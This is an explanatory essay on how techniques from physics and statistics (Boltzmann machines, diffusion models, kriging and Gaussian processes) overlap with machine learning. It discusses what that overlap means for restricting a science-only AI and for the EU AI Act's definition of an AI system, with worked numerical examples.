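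Learning this way was slow. The partition function Z has 2ᴺ terms for N spins, which is more than 10³⁰ for a hundred of them, so the model's correlations have to be estimated by running the network and observing it. Ackley and colleagues tested small networks in which two groups of units had to agree on a code through a few hidden units. With four units in each group and two hidden units, all 250 tests succeeded. The median was 110 learning cycles, but one test needed 1,810. With eight units in each group and three hidden units, 4,000 cycles were enough in only 16 of 20 runs. Even for this early machine, the equations did not supply the step size or the time to spend measuring correlations, and the team chose both mainly by trying out values.

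### Proteins as magnets

Biologists fit the same model to proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a compact shape, bringing together positions that are far apart along the chain. If two positions touch, a change in one often requires a matching change in the other for the protein to keep its shape. Touching positions should therefore vary together across versions of a protein from many species.

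Correlation alone is a poor guide to contact, as adding a third spin to the two-spin example shows. The first spin is coupled to the second, and the second to the third, with J = 0.549. The first and third have no coupling, yet their correlation is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because both are coupled to the second. Someone who ranks pairs by correlation might therefore report a contact that doesn't exist, whereas fitting the couplings correctly gives J(1,3) = 0.

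Models of real proteins need 21 states per position instead of two, one for each of the 20 amino acids and one for a gap. In Nguyen and colleagues' results for part of SigmaE, a protein of the bacterium *E. coli*, about half of the 20 most strongly correlated pairs of positions were far apart in the folded protein. Choosing pairs by fitted coupling instead reduced that share considerably. Researchers have used the same approach to describe the joint firing of 40 neurons in a salamander's retina and to estimate how mutations affect the fitness of HIV.

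Withholding the rule from a science-only AI would therefore take away a working scientific method. The loss would be smaller for protein structure than it once was, because neural networks trained on sequences and known structures have also succeeded there, as Nguyen and colleagues already mention. But anyone withholding machine learning would have to withhold those networks too.

A developer who keeps the inverse Ising problem but leaves out hidden units, the distinctively machine-learning part, is unlikely to keep the two separate for long, because scientists have their own reasons to want hidden units. Electrodes record only some of the neurons in a piece of tissue, and two recorded neurons may fire together because an unrecorded one drives both. Someone who knows how to fit couplings and suspects this only has to add the unrecorded neuron to the model as a hidden unit.

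### Running noise backward

Boltzmann machines are slow largely because of Z. Diffusion models, the method behind many image generators, avoid this problem by learning the *score* instead. For a continuous variable x with probability density p(x), the score is the slope of ln p(x), which points towards more probable values. If p = e^(−E)/Z, the score is the slope of −E, which in physics is a force, because Z is the same for every x and so ln Z has zero slope.

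A diffusion model starts by destroying data. It takes an example, such as a photograph stored as a list of brightness values, and adds random noise little by little until nothing of the picture remains. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, write this as

dx = f(x, t) dt + g(t) dw

Here f is a steady drift, dw is a tiny random kick, and g sets the strength of the kicks. Physicists use equations like this to describe how a speck of dust moves when water molecules jostle it. The forward process has no learned parameters.

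The mathematics for going the other way is older than the application. Anderson (1982), in *Reverse-time diffusion equation models*, showed that most processes of this kind have a counterpart that runs backward in time. In the notation of Song and colleagues it is

dx = [f(x, t) − g(t)² × score] dt + g(t) dw

with time now decreasing. Everything in the equation is known except the score of the noisy data at each moment. Given the score, one can start from pure noise, run the equation backward and end with a new picture.

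Suppose each data point is a single number drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 with variance 3, the forward process has no drift, and g = 1, so the noise adds 1 to the variance per unit of time. At time 1 the variance is 4 and the score is −x/4, which is −0.5 at x = 2. A step back in time of 0.1 moves that point to 1.95 and adds random noise with variance 0.1. Across the whole population, the shift toward 0 reduces the variance from 4 to about 3.8, and the noise raises it to about 3.9, which was the variance at time 0.9.

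Nobody has a formula for the score of photographs, so a neural network has to learn it, which it can do by ordinary regression. The people training the network added the noise themselves, so they know which original x0 produced each noisy value x. In the example, they can calculate −(x − x0)/t for every pair and train the network to predict it from x and t alone. Because the network doesn't receive x0, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the average of this quantity over all the originals that could have led to x. For x = 2 at time 1, those originals average 1.5, so the best prediction is −(2 − 1.5)/1 = −0.5, which is the score.

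This is the least-squares fitting of the spring example with a far more flexible formula in place of y = wx.

### What physics supplied and what had to be added

Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues introduced the first diffusion model in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015). They took the idea of gradually converting one distribution into another from nonequilibrium statistical physics, where Christopher Jarzynski had used it in 1997. They also used the concept of a quasi-static process, a change so slow that the system stays close to equilibrium and can retrace its path. Citing a 1949 paper by the mathematician William Feller, they explained that if each step that adds noise is small enough, the step that reverses it has the same mathematical form, so only its average and spread need to be estimated. They pointed out that this reduces estimating a whole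 probability distribution to regression.

Song and colleagues gave a general form that covers both the 2015 line of work and another family of models, which learned scores at a series of noise levels. They showed that the two are step-by-step approximations to different equations of the same type, so a model can be run backward with standard numerical methods for such equations.

| Method | From physics and probability | Added to make it learn |
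|---|---|---|
| Hopfield network | Ising energy, settling into low-energy states | couplings chosen to store patterns |
| Boltzmann machine | Boltzmann distribution, Metropolis algorithm, slow cooling | couplings fitted to data, hidden units |
| Diffusion model | random diffusion, its reversal in time, quasi-static change | a score fitted by regression, usually with a neural network |

The additions are short, and most of them are also general tools. Fitting couplings is maximum likelihood, a standard statistical method, and learning a score is regression. In principle, a diffusion model does not even need a neural network. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues used one throughout but remarked that many other function-fitting techniques would also work. A system with knowledge of stochastic processes and regression would have all the parts of a diffusion model, even if its training data contained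 nothing about machine learning.

Putting them together might still take a long time. Anderson wanted to reduce noise in signals. According to an archive entry at the Australian Academy of Science, *Drafts and reprint of paper "Reverse-time diffusion equation models" by Anderson*, his paper attracted no comment for about forty years, until image generators made it his second most cited. As with backpropagation, though, the people who had the equation mostly weren't trying to do what machine learning researchers later did with it. A scientist who wants to sample typical configurations of a complicated molecule has a much better reason to try running a noise process backward than a signal engineer had in 1982.

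The Boltzmann machine offers some evidence that people discover a method sooner when they have the right goal. Ackley and colleagues reported that several other groups had independently applied statistical mechanics to searches in parallel networks, and cited two papers from 1983. But these groups already wanted networks that could solve such problems, and they worked in the same few years with many of the same ideas available. A science-only AI would start with less of that context.

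Someone who knows the equations must also settle many choices by experiment. Song and colleagues compared ways of running a trained model backward on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, using an error score for generated images where lower is better. With the same amount of computing, one model scored 4.74 using only steps along the reverse equation, 20.43 using only corrections to the sample at each noise level, and 3.60 using both. The theory permits all three methods. Song and colleagues also credited better network designs, along with the new sampling methods, for bringing one family of models level with its rival. These choices are part of the training recipes, and few of them appear in the physics literature.

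### The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics

On 8 October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the Nobel Prize in Physics to Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for basic work that made machine learning with neural networks possible. Its announcement, *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024), cited both the work's use of physics and its usefulness to physicists. Hopfield had described his network with an energy equivalent to that of a spin system, and Hinton had built on it with statistical physics. Ellen Moons, who chaired the Nobel Committee for Physics, said that physicists use neural networks in a vast range of areas, including the design of new materials. The Academy's longer scientific background (2024) went further, stating that with neural networks "the boundaries of physics are extended".

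Some physicists objected that the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics had gone to computer science. In their view, Hopfield and Hinton had used equations from the physics of magnets to build neural networks, without learning anything new about magnets. The prize citation can be read as supporting this view, since the achievement it names is machine learning.

Moons's point about usefulness doesn't answer this objection. Physicists also depend on computers and statistics, but few people would call a faster processor a discovery in physics just because physicists depend on it. Hopfield's own answer is better. *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024*, a defence of the award on a personal website, quotes him as saying "physics is not what you're working on, but how you're working on it". He had approached molecular biology and the brain this way for years.

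*The recent Physics and Chemistry Nobel Prizes* gives another reply, which doesn't depend on a definition. Physicists who studied spin glasses (magnets whose couplings have mixed signs, so that no arrangement satisfies them all) later developed their own theories of learning. In "double descent", a model's errors on new data fall, rise and then fall again as the model grows. The article says that this pattern first appeared in the physics literature, in work on simple networks called perceptrons. If that is right, physicists have discovered something about learning systems as well as supplying equations to the people who build them.

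The objectors sorted knowledge by subject, so they counted the Ising model as physics and the Boltzmann machine as computer science, even though the same equation describes both. Hopfield sorted it by method, which puts both in physics. A developer choosing the reading for a science-only AI would need the objectors' rule, because Hopfield's would let in the Boltzmann machine, which the developer wants to keep out. But the objectors' rule classifies an equation only by its use, and someone who has learned this one for magnets can also apply it to Boltzmann machines.

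Labels would not help much in applying either rule. The Academy's popular background to the prize introduces the Boltzmann machine under the heading "Classification using nineteenth-century physics" and explains in plain language how the machine learns from examples. A data filter that kept physics and dropped computer science would probably keep that page.

Current research mixes fields just as much. Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025), in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*, review how scientists use Hopfield's equations to model how cells specialize and molecules assemble themselves. *Emergence of Nonequilibrium Latent Cycles in Unsupervised Generative Modeling* (2025) cites work by Ito and co-workers in *Physical Review X* that draws on nonequilibrium thermodynamics to study the trade-off between speed and accuracy in diffusion models. It also cites papers on how enzymes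 correct errors when they copy DNA, and a chapter on a trick for training deep Boltzmann machines. A filter that dropped every document citing such a chapter would also drop some thermodynamics research.

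## Kriging and Gaussian processes, one method under two names

Mining engineers use kriging to estimate how much metal lies between boreholes, and machine learning researchers use the same formula under the name Gaussian process regression. One could say that machine learning added the hidden units to the Boltzmann machine, but kriging has no comparable addition. If there is a boundary between kriging and Gaussian process regression, it has to depend on what people use the formula for.

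### Ore between the boreholes

In 1951 Danie Krige, a South African mining engineer, published a study of why gold mines misjudged their ore. The mines valued each block of rock from samples taken around its edges. Blocks with very rich samples usually turned out poorer than estimated, and blocks with very poor samples richer, because extreme samples are partly due to chance. Krige corrected for this with regression, pulling each estimate toward the mine's average by an amount that depended on how well samples had predicted blocks in the past.

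The French mathematician Georges Matheron turned this into a general theory and named the method after Krige, publishing an account in English in 1963. He described how similarity fades with distance using the *variogram*, which is half the average squared difference between values a given distance apart. If the average and variance are the same everywhere, subtracting the variogram from the variance gives the covariance, a measure of how strongly the values at two places vary together. The Soviet meteorologist Lev Gandin published essentially the same method for interpolating weather measurements, also in 1963.

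### The prediction and its variance

Write each measurement as a departure from a known average. The estimate at an unmeasured place, and the variance of its error, are then

prediction = kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = v − kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k

Here y is the list of measurements, k lists the covariance between the target and each measured place, and K is a table of the covariances among the measured places. The noise variance σ² describes how unreliable a single measurement is. I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the noise adds only to each measurement's own variance. The raised −1 stands for solving a set of linear equations, and v is the variance at the target before any measurements.

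Suppose there is one borehole, with a measured value of 2. The covariance with the target is 0.8, the prior variance is 1 at both places, and the noise variance is 0.25. The tables shrink to single numbers:

prediction = 0.8 × 2 / (1 + 0.25) = 1.28

variance = 1 − 0.8² / (1 + 0.25) = 0.488

| Quantity | Value | In mining | In machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance with the target | 0.8 | read off the variogram | kernel |
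| Noise variance | 0.25 | part of the "nugget effect" | observation noise |
| Prediction | 1.28 | simple kriging estimate | posterior mean |
| Variance | 0.488 | kriging variance | posterior variance |

The table K matters once there are several boreholes. If a second one also gives 2 and has the same covariance of 0.8 with the target, the result depends on the covariance between the two boreholes. When that covariance is 0.9, the second borehole adds little, and the prediction rises to 1.49 with a variance of 0.40. When it is 0.4, the two are closer to independent evidence, and the prediction rises to 1.94 with a variance of 0.22.

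The two fields usually derive the formula differently. A mining engineer looks for the weight w that minimizes the expected squared error. For the single borehole this error is 1 − 1.6w + 1.25w², which is smallest at w = 0.64, so the estimate is 0.64 × 2 = 1.28. A machine learning researcher assumes that the values at all places jointly follow a bell curve (a Gaussian process) and works out what the measurement implies about the target. The mining derivation needs only averages and covariances. Adding the bell curve assumption gives a full distribution, with a 95 percent chance that the true value lies between about −0.09 and 2.65.

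Kriging and Gaussian processes differ somewhat more in practice than in theory. Mining engineers often treat the average as unknown, a variant called ordinary kriging. With only one borehole, it returns the measured value, 2, with a variance of 0.65. A Gaussian process gives the same answer if the user assumes almost nothing about the average. Machine learning researchers also work with many inputs, whereas miners have two or three map coordinates. The researchers usually choose the covariance function with an optimizer instead of fitting a curve to the variogram, but statisticians fitted covariances by maximum likelihood before machine learning researchers did.

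### Very wide networks

Machine learning researchers arrived at the formula by way of neural networks. In 1996 Radford Neal, who was looking for a sensible way to apply Bayesian statistics to networks, considered one with a single hidden layer and random weights:

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ vⱼ hⱼ(x)

Here hⱼ(x) is the output of hidden unit j, vⱼ is a random weight with mean zero, and N is the number of hidden units. The network's output is a sum of N independent random terms, so by the central limit theorem its distribution approaches a Gaussian as N grows. The joint distribution of the outputs for any set of inputs also approaches a Gaussian, which makes the network a Gaussian process in the limit. Its covariance for two inputs is the average of h(x)h(x′) multiplied by the variance of the weights v. Christopher Williams and Carl Rasmussen took up the idea the same year and used Gaussian processes for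 regression without a network. In their later textbook, they acknowledge that geostatisticians call the method kriging.

The covariance of 0.8 in the borehole example could have come from such a network. Its hidden units would turn negative values into zero, with incoming weights drawn from a bell curve and no constant terms, and its output weights would give each output a variance of 1. If two inputs are drawn as arrows of equal length, 40 degrees apart, the covariance between their outputs is then 0.80. A measurement of 2 at one input, with noise variance 0.25, would therefore give a prediction of 1.28 at the other. Averaging the predictions of a vast number of these wide networks, drawn at random, with more weight on those that fit the measurement, would give the same number.

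In 2018 two groups, one led by Jaehoon Lee and the other by Alexander Matthews, extended the result to networks with many layers by applying much the same argument layer by layer.

This makes the boundary harder to draw, since a mine surveyor's interpolation formula also exactly describes one kind of neural network, though only in the limit of infinite width. In that limit, the hidden units stay as random as they began, whatever the data. Networks in practical use adapt their hidden units during training, and much of their success comes from that. Someone who knew only kriging would have the prediction rule for the limiting case, but would still have to discover that narrower, trained networks can do better on images or text.

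### Breiman's two cultures

Perhaps purpose can mark the boundary if the formula cannot. The best-known attempt to divide data analysis by purpose is Leo Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001), which describes two cultures. In the data modelling culture, statisticians assume that a particular random process produced the data, estimate its parameters, and check the fit. In the algorithmic modelling culture, people treat the process as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts well on data they have set aside. Breiman estimated that 98 percent of statisticians belonged to the data modelling culture. He listed neural networks among the tools of the algorithmic modelling culture, which had developed mostly outside statistics, among young computer scientists.

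One example is Breiman's project for the US Environmental Protection Agency, which wanted to determine whether a compound contained chlorine from its mass spectrum alone (a record of the weights of its fragments). Breiman built a decision tree from a set of 1,500 yes–no questions about the spectrum. He had 30,000 known compounds, set 5,000 aside for testing, and got 95 percent accuracy. When he described the tree method to a prominent statistician, the statistician first asked, "What's the model for the data?"

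Kriging fits both descriptions. It starts from an assumed random process, as data modellers do, but miners judge its predictions by the ore they extract. Linear regression also fits both. Breiman's main example of careless data modelling was a regression that a statistician had used to look for sex discrimination in faculty salaries, without checking whether a linear model suited the data. Yet Breiman had used large linear regressions purely to predict ozone levels in Los Angeles, fitting them to five years of data and testing them on two more. That project failed because it gave too many false alarms.

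Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac gave a longer example in a comment printed with Breiman's paper. In the 1960s and 1970s the company's engineers turned 24 monthly bills and payments into roughly 10,000 features and fitted a score to them. They ran no significance tests and cared only about performance on a test sample. Hoadley called them charter members of the algorithmic culture. He later had considerable success with logistic regression, a standard tool of the data modellers, and advised using such tools but ignoring the textbook advice about them.

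### The replies

The statistician David Cox disagreed with Breiman's main argument. He preferred to start from a scientific question rather than from data, and he noted that people often need predictions for conditions unlike those in which the data were gathered. His examples were the course of the variant CJD epidemic in Britain and how cutting medical X-rays by a tenth would affect cancer rates. A black box fitted to past cases is a poor guide to either. Cox accepted, somewhat reluctantly, that a black box may be the better choice for short-term economic forecasts and flood warnings. He also agreed with Breiman that statistics would be poorer if it excluded such work for lacking an explicit basis in probability.

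Bradley Efron objected that the two purposes are not so separate. If drug A does better than drug B in 20 patients, a significance test assesses whether it would still do better in all possible patients, which is a kind of prediction. He also thought prediction alone is only occasionally enough. The post office needs only a method that reads handwritten addresses correctly, but most statistical surveys ultimately aim to find causes.

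Efron also remarked that the new algorithms, which have more adjustable numbers than data points, must owe their success to some form of biased estimation. Kriging also relies on biased estimation. It turns a measurement of 2 into an estimate of 1.28, so the estimate will usually be too low where the true grade is far above average. Mines accept this bias because the errors are smaller overall. If Efron is right, Krige was already using one of the central ideas of modern machine learning in 1951.

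In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), David Donoho renamed the two cultures generative and predictive modelling. He attributed much of the success of predictive modelling to a way of organizing research in which someone publishes a data set, teams compete to predict a hidden part of it, and a referee scores them all by the same rule. If Donoho is right, the distinctive part of the predictive culture can be described in one sentence, and a science-only AI that understood the value of held-out data could adopt it without further reading.

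Efron's later essay, published in 2020, separates prediction from estimation and from attribution, which means deciding which factors matter. *Efron Updates breiman's "two cultures" essay*, a post on the blog Mad (Data) Scientist, presents it as an update of Breiman's essay. Efron regarded neural networks and other large prediction algorithms as successors to the regression tradition. An algorithm can predict well from many weak signals, none of which would count as an established cause, so good prediction doesn't show which factors matter.

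The dispute has continued. Bradic and Zhu (2021) wrote in *Comments on Leo Breiman's paper "Statistical Modeling"* that the success of deep learning had brought statisticians back to the same crossroads. In *The Two Cultures*, Robert Kass wrote that after twenty years he still thought Breiman had mischaracterized science by putting prediction before explanation.

If this division determined what a science-only AI may know, it would wrongly exclude flood forecasts and Breiman's chlorine detector, which are ordinary scientific work. It would also wrongly admit research on how neural networks learn, because that research aims at explanation. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Timothy Nguyen distinguishes rigour that produces understanding from rigour that produces reliable performance, and argues that deep learning has advanced mainly through performance while understanding lags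 behind. An AI that helped to improve that understanding would be working in the explaining culture, and it might speed up AI development more than one that only tuned a prediction.

### A transformer that does statistics

TabPFN, a model for data in tables, is hard to place in either culture. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, which repeatedly forms weighted averages of its inputs. But it does a task that statisticians have long done. Given some rows with known outcomes and a new row without one, it returns a probability distribution for the missing outcome. In *TabPFN*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) explain the model to fellow statisticians as approximate Bayesian inference.

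Its developers generated about 130 million artificial data sets, each from a randomly chosen network of causes and effects in which every variable depends on its causes and some noise. They hid the outcomes of some rows in each data set and trained the transformer, by stochastic gradient descent, to give high probability to the hidden outcomes. The loss is lowest when the model's predicted probabilities are the ones that follow from the visible rows and the way the developers generate data. After training, the model can predict outcomes for a new table in one pass, without changing its weights.

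If the developers had drawn the artificial data from the Gaussian process in the borehole example, the ideal transformer, given a measurement of 2, would predict a bell curve centred on 1.28 with a variance of 0.488. Samuel Müller and colleagues, who introduced this type of training in 2022, showed that a transformer can imitate Gaussian processes almost perfectly. Training then puts the kriging formula into the transformer's weights without anyone programming it.

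Zhang and colleagues tested TabPFN on three problems from recent papers in leading statistics journals, using the papers' simulations. When estimating how a treatment's effect varies between people, it had a lower median error than an automated machine learning system in 209 of 216 comparisons. It did less well on a separate benchmark where who received treatment depended strongly on personal characteristics, until they added a correction borrowed from an existing Bayesian method. In linear problems where only one or a few of 100 variables mattered, two specialized statistical methods tended to beat it.

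Zhang and colleagues found that TabPFN and Gaussian process regression perform similarly. Across five real data sets, TabPFN's 95 percent intervals contained the true value 95.2 percent of the time on average, compared with 93.8 percent for the Gaussian process. They think TabPFN is promising enough for statisticians to consider seriously alongside established methods.

By Breiman's criteria, TabPFN is a black box with about seven million parameters that people judge by its predictions. But it also rests on an explicit assumption about how data arise, so it shares the weakness that Breiman saw in data models. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) cautions that the model's probabilities are trustworthy only for tasks that resemble its artificial training data, so its suitability for bank loans has to be tested. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation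 Models* (2026) also links the model's estimates of uncertainty to the assumptions built into the artificial data.

### Sorting uses and sorting text

A developer could set aside prediction and explanation and use a narrower rule that lets the AI use statistics for anything except building or improving AI systems. This is much more workable. It would allow the AI to estimate ore but not to design a language model, whatever mathematics the two tasks share. Anthropic's limits on help with frontier model development follow this type of rule. A law could also regulate AI by its uses, without deciding which equations count as AI.

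The rule depends on someone knowing the use, which may not be clear from a request involving Gaussian processes. Mining companies can use the prediction and variance together to decide where to drill next, favoring sites where the estimate is high or very uncertain. Machine learning engineers use the same reasoning, under the name Bayesian optimization, to decide which training settings to try next. In the worked example, the borehole could be a training run and its grade the run's score, measured as a departure from the average. A run at one learning rate scored 2, and a nearby learning rate has a covariance of 0.8 with it. The predicted score at the nearby rate is 1.28, with a variance of 0.488. If a user sends only the numbers and asks where to measure next, the AI cannot tell whether they come from a mine or a training run.

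Purpose is even less useful for filtering data, because the same text can serve several kinds of reader, as the Academy's popular account of the Boltzmann machine does. *Tabular foundation model for GEOAI benchmark problems BM/AirportSoilProperties/2/2025* (2025) applies TabPFN to soil properties, a task close to what Krige's successors do with kriging. It describes the transformer's architecture and its training on artificial data for ground engineers. The credit-risk review does much the same for bankers. A filter that sorted by intended use would keep both papers, along with an outline of how to pretrain a transformer. A stricter filter could remove them with modest loss to soil science, but it would still have to keep the kriging formula, from which a reader can work out the ideal answers for a transformer trained on Gaussian process data.

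## The European Union's legal line between AI systems, statistics and optimization

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on particular uses of software, such as deciding who gets credit, but only when the software is an "AI system". The Act therefore has to define that term. The drafters first tried to define AI by technique but abandoned that approach. The final definition depends on how a system comes to produce its outputs, and under the official guidance, the system's purpose also matters.

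### From a list of techniques to a definition

The European Commission's 2021 proposal, reproduced in *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), counted software as AI if its developers had used a technique listed in Annex I and it could generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The annex listed machine learning first, then logic- and knowledge-based approaches such as expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. The third and last entry was "Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods".

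That third entry covers much of the general tools. The spring fit would count as both statistics and optimization, and a program that finds the shortest route between two towns would count as search. Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, reports that critics objected mainly because the list would have covered many conventional programs. Others worried that it would miss future techniques and that nobody could update it fast enough.

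In late 2022 the Council of the European Union (2022), which represents the member states, dropped the third entry to separate AI from "more classical software systems". But the definition still included statistical methods. According to Poretschkin, the Council's text listed logistic regression, a standard statistical method, as a machine learning technique.

The Act that became law in 2024 defines AI systems without a list of techniques. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Under Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the capability to infer is a key characteristic of AI. This capability includes deriving models or algorithms from data, and goes beyond "basic data processing" by enabling learning,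 reasoning or modelling. The definition excludes systems that only carry out rules defined by people.

"Inference" is an awkward word to base the legal line on because it already has other technical meanings. Statisticians use it for drawing conclusions about a population from a sample, and machine learning engineers use it for running a trained model on new data. The Act's meaning is closer to what engineers call training. Taken literally, that meaning covers the spring example, because fitting w to two measurements derives a model, y = 2x, from data. The model then predicts a stretch of 6 cm for a load of 3 kg.

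The autonomy requirement doesn't exclude the spring either. The Commission considers a system autonomous enough if it generates the output by itself after someone types in the inputs. Poretschkin points out that ordinary software does this too, so the distinction between AI and other software depends almost entirely on inference.

### The four exclusions

On 6 February 2025 the European Commission published its interpretation of the AI Act's definition, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines exclude four groups of systems, though the Commission concedes that some of these can infer "in a narrow manner".

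| Excluded systems | The Commission's reason | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for improving mathematical optimization | they can infer, but do not go beyond basic data processing | learned approximations of clouds in a weather model, allocation of satellite bandwidth |
| Basic data processing | they follow fixed instructions, with no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage | database filters, ordinary spreadsheets, sales dashboards |
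| Classical heuristics | they apply predefined rules instead of learning from data | a chess program that searches ahead using the minimax algorithm |
| Simple prediction | a basic statistical learning rule can achieve the same performance | last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast |

Whether software meets the EU's definition of an AI system depends heavily on its output. A sales dashboard, for example, may calculate averages and trends for each region, but it falls outside the definition because it doesn't recommend which products to promote.

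The exclusion for simple prediction turns on degree, because an average is also a regression. Suppose someone fits the constant c to the measurements 2 and 4 by least squares. The loss is

L(c) = ½[(c − 2)² + (c − 4)²]

and its slope, 2c − 6, is zero at c = 3, which is the average. Replacing c with wx gives the spring model, and adding more terms gives the regressions that banks use. The Commission excludes the first of these and doesn't say how many terms it takes to leave the exclusion.

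The chess example is harder to defend, because elsewhere in the guidelines the Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based techniques that count as AI. Minimax, which looks for the best move assuming the opponent will also play well, is a textbook search method. The Commission has therefore brought back part of the abandoned third entry of Annex I while excluding one of the best-known examples of what it covered.

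### A credit score

Logistic regression turns facts about a loan applicant into a probability of default:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)))

The x's describe the applicant, and fitting the model to past loans sets the w's and b. The formula also describes a single neuron with an S-shaped output, and the probability that a unit in a Boltzmann machine switches on has the same form. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, so a bank may face extensive obligations if its regression is an AI system.

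The guidelines exclude systems used to "accelerate and approximate traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression". Bertuzzi's *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* (2025) reported that this removed systems based on logistic regression from the definition. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) gave the same interpretation and predicted a large effect on credit risk and insurance underwriting.

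The Irish Council for Civil Liberties reached the opposite conclusion in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). It argues that the Commission excluded regression only as an aid to optimization. The guidelines distinguish adjustments that make a system compute more efficiently from adjustments to its "decision making models". A regression that helps decide who gets a benefit or a loan involves the second kind.

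ICCL's reading fits the grammar better, since a credit score doesn't accelerate anything. But the Commission concedes in its next sentence that "those models" can infer, and "those models" seems to mean the regressions. Poretschkin also notes that speeding up an optimization method generally plays no part in regression, so the Commission's choice of example is hard to explain on the literal reading.

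Poretschkin tries to make the question more precise with a scale for how much of a system the data determine, drawing on Breiman's two cultures. At level 0, people fix everything. At level 1, people choose the formula and the data determine its numbers. At level 2, the data also select from structures that people have listed, such as different sets of variables. At level 3, the data build the structure, as in a decision tree, and at level 4 they also determine the features, as in a deep neural network. Poretschkin considers level 0 clearly outside the Act and levels 3 and 4 clearly inside. The status of levels 1 and 2 depends on how one reads the guidelines.

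To test the scale, Poretschkin built two credit scorecards from a public set of 150,000 borrowers. Both use logistic regression on grouped data, such as income brackets. For the first, a decision tree chose the brackets and an automatic procedure chose the variables. For the second, people made both choices by hand, using summary statistics. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who didn't, the first scorecard rated the defaulter as riskier about 85.2 percent of the time and the second about 85.0 percent.

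In places the two scorecards are nearly identical. Both group borrowers by how often they have been 30 to 59 days late with a payment: never, once, or at least twice. The automatic scorecard gives these groups 8, −13 and −28 points, and the manual one 8, −14 and −29. Since 20 points double the odds of repayment, being late at least twice rather than never divides the odds by about 3.5 in both. Yet the automatic scorecard is at level 3 and the manual one at level 1, so the first is an AI system while the second may not be.

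A bank could move a scorecard from one level to the other by hand. On Poretschkin's account, merging two similar brackets that the tree produced leaves the scorecard at level 3, because the structure still comes from the data. Replacing all the tree's brackets with hand-chosen ones removes that capability to infer, although the regression formula stays the same.

### A kriging map

The guidelines do not mention kriging, the method mining engineers use to estimate ore between boreholes. The Commission suggests that long, established use may indicate that a system for improving optimization doesn't go beyond basic data processing. This remark doesn't support excluding kriging, even though mines have used it for decades, because kriging is itself the established method rather than a way to speed one up.

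The exclusion for simple prediction covers only part of the map. Far from any borehole, where the measurements have no covariance with the target, the formula returns the mine's average, much like the Commission's examples. Close to a borehole, its estimate depends on the distances and covariances among all the samples. The same formula applies everywhere, and there is no obvious distance at which simple prediction ends.

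Poretschkin's scale doesn't settle how to classify kriging either. Kriging looks like level 1 if a surveyor chooses the shape of the variogram and fits only its parameters, and like level 2 if software picks the best of several shapes. But machine learning researchers would call the same calculation a kernel method, and the scale puts kernel methods, which predict from similarities between data points, at level 3. The formula could therefore fall on either side of the line, depending on which field's description is used.

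A mining company may not need to know whether its software counts as an AI system. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, since most duties apply only to uses that threaten people's safety or rights. Mapping where to drill is probably not such a use, but using a model to decide which miners to hire might be.

### A neural network inside a climate model

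Climate models divide the atmosphere into boxes too large to contain individual clouds, so they need a rough formula for what clouds do. Modellers can replace that formula with a neural network trained on detailed simulations. The Commission's guidelines include a very similar example, in which machine learning models approximate cloud microphysics or turbulence to make forecasts faster. The Commission places such systems outside the definition of an AI system.

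The Commission excludes the network because it speeds up an established physical model and does not change how anyone makes decisions. This reason does not depend on the mathematics. The network may have many layers and learn by backpropagation, which would put it at the top of Poretschkin's scale. A network with the same design that learned to forecast directly from past weather, instead of speeding up a physical model, would not qualify for this exclusion.

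Networks that make a physical model more accurate are harder to classify. The European weather centre's correction network, described earlier, reduces errors in the centre's forecasts, whereas the Commission's explanation is about computational performance, and its satellite example has "similar performance to established methods". But the Commission also excludes systems that estimate parameters for established physics models, which is close to what the correction network does.

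A credit score with a dozen adjustable numbers may therefore be an AI system while a deep network with millions of them is not. This distinction would make no sense as a classification of mathematics, but it is defensible in a law meant to protect people, since a bank's decision can harm an applicant and a faster cloud calculation probably won't.

### Criticism and the 2026 amendments

Several critics objected to the reasoning behind the exclusions. ICCL noted that under recital 12 the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing, whereas the Commission claims that some optimization systems can infer without going beyond it. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act* found the same contradiction. ICCL also called it bizarre to treat a method's age as relevant. Age is partly defensible as a rough guide, because banks and regulators have had decades to learn how regression goes wrong. But it would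 fail badly as a test for machine learning, because control engineers have used the adjoint method since about 1960.

*EU*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, finds the exclusion of mathematical optimization odd because many AI tools just solve optimization problems. A single neuron does the same arithmetic as a linear regression, and *How many neurons must a system compute* (2025), from Technology's Legal Edge, asks why a sufficiently large collection of neurons should become AI when the regression is traditional software.

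A legal line doesn't need a natural threshold, since laws often divide a continuum at a somewhat arbitrary point, as speed limits do. But a speed limit is a specific number, and the Commission gives none. Poretschkin's scale is an improvement because it measures what the data determine instead of counting neurons. However, it can assign different levels to two scorecards that treat applicants almost identically.

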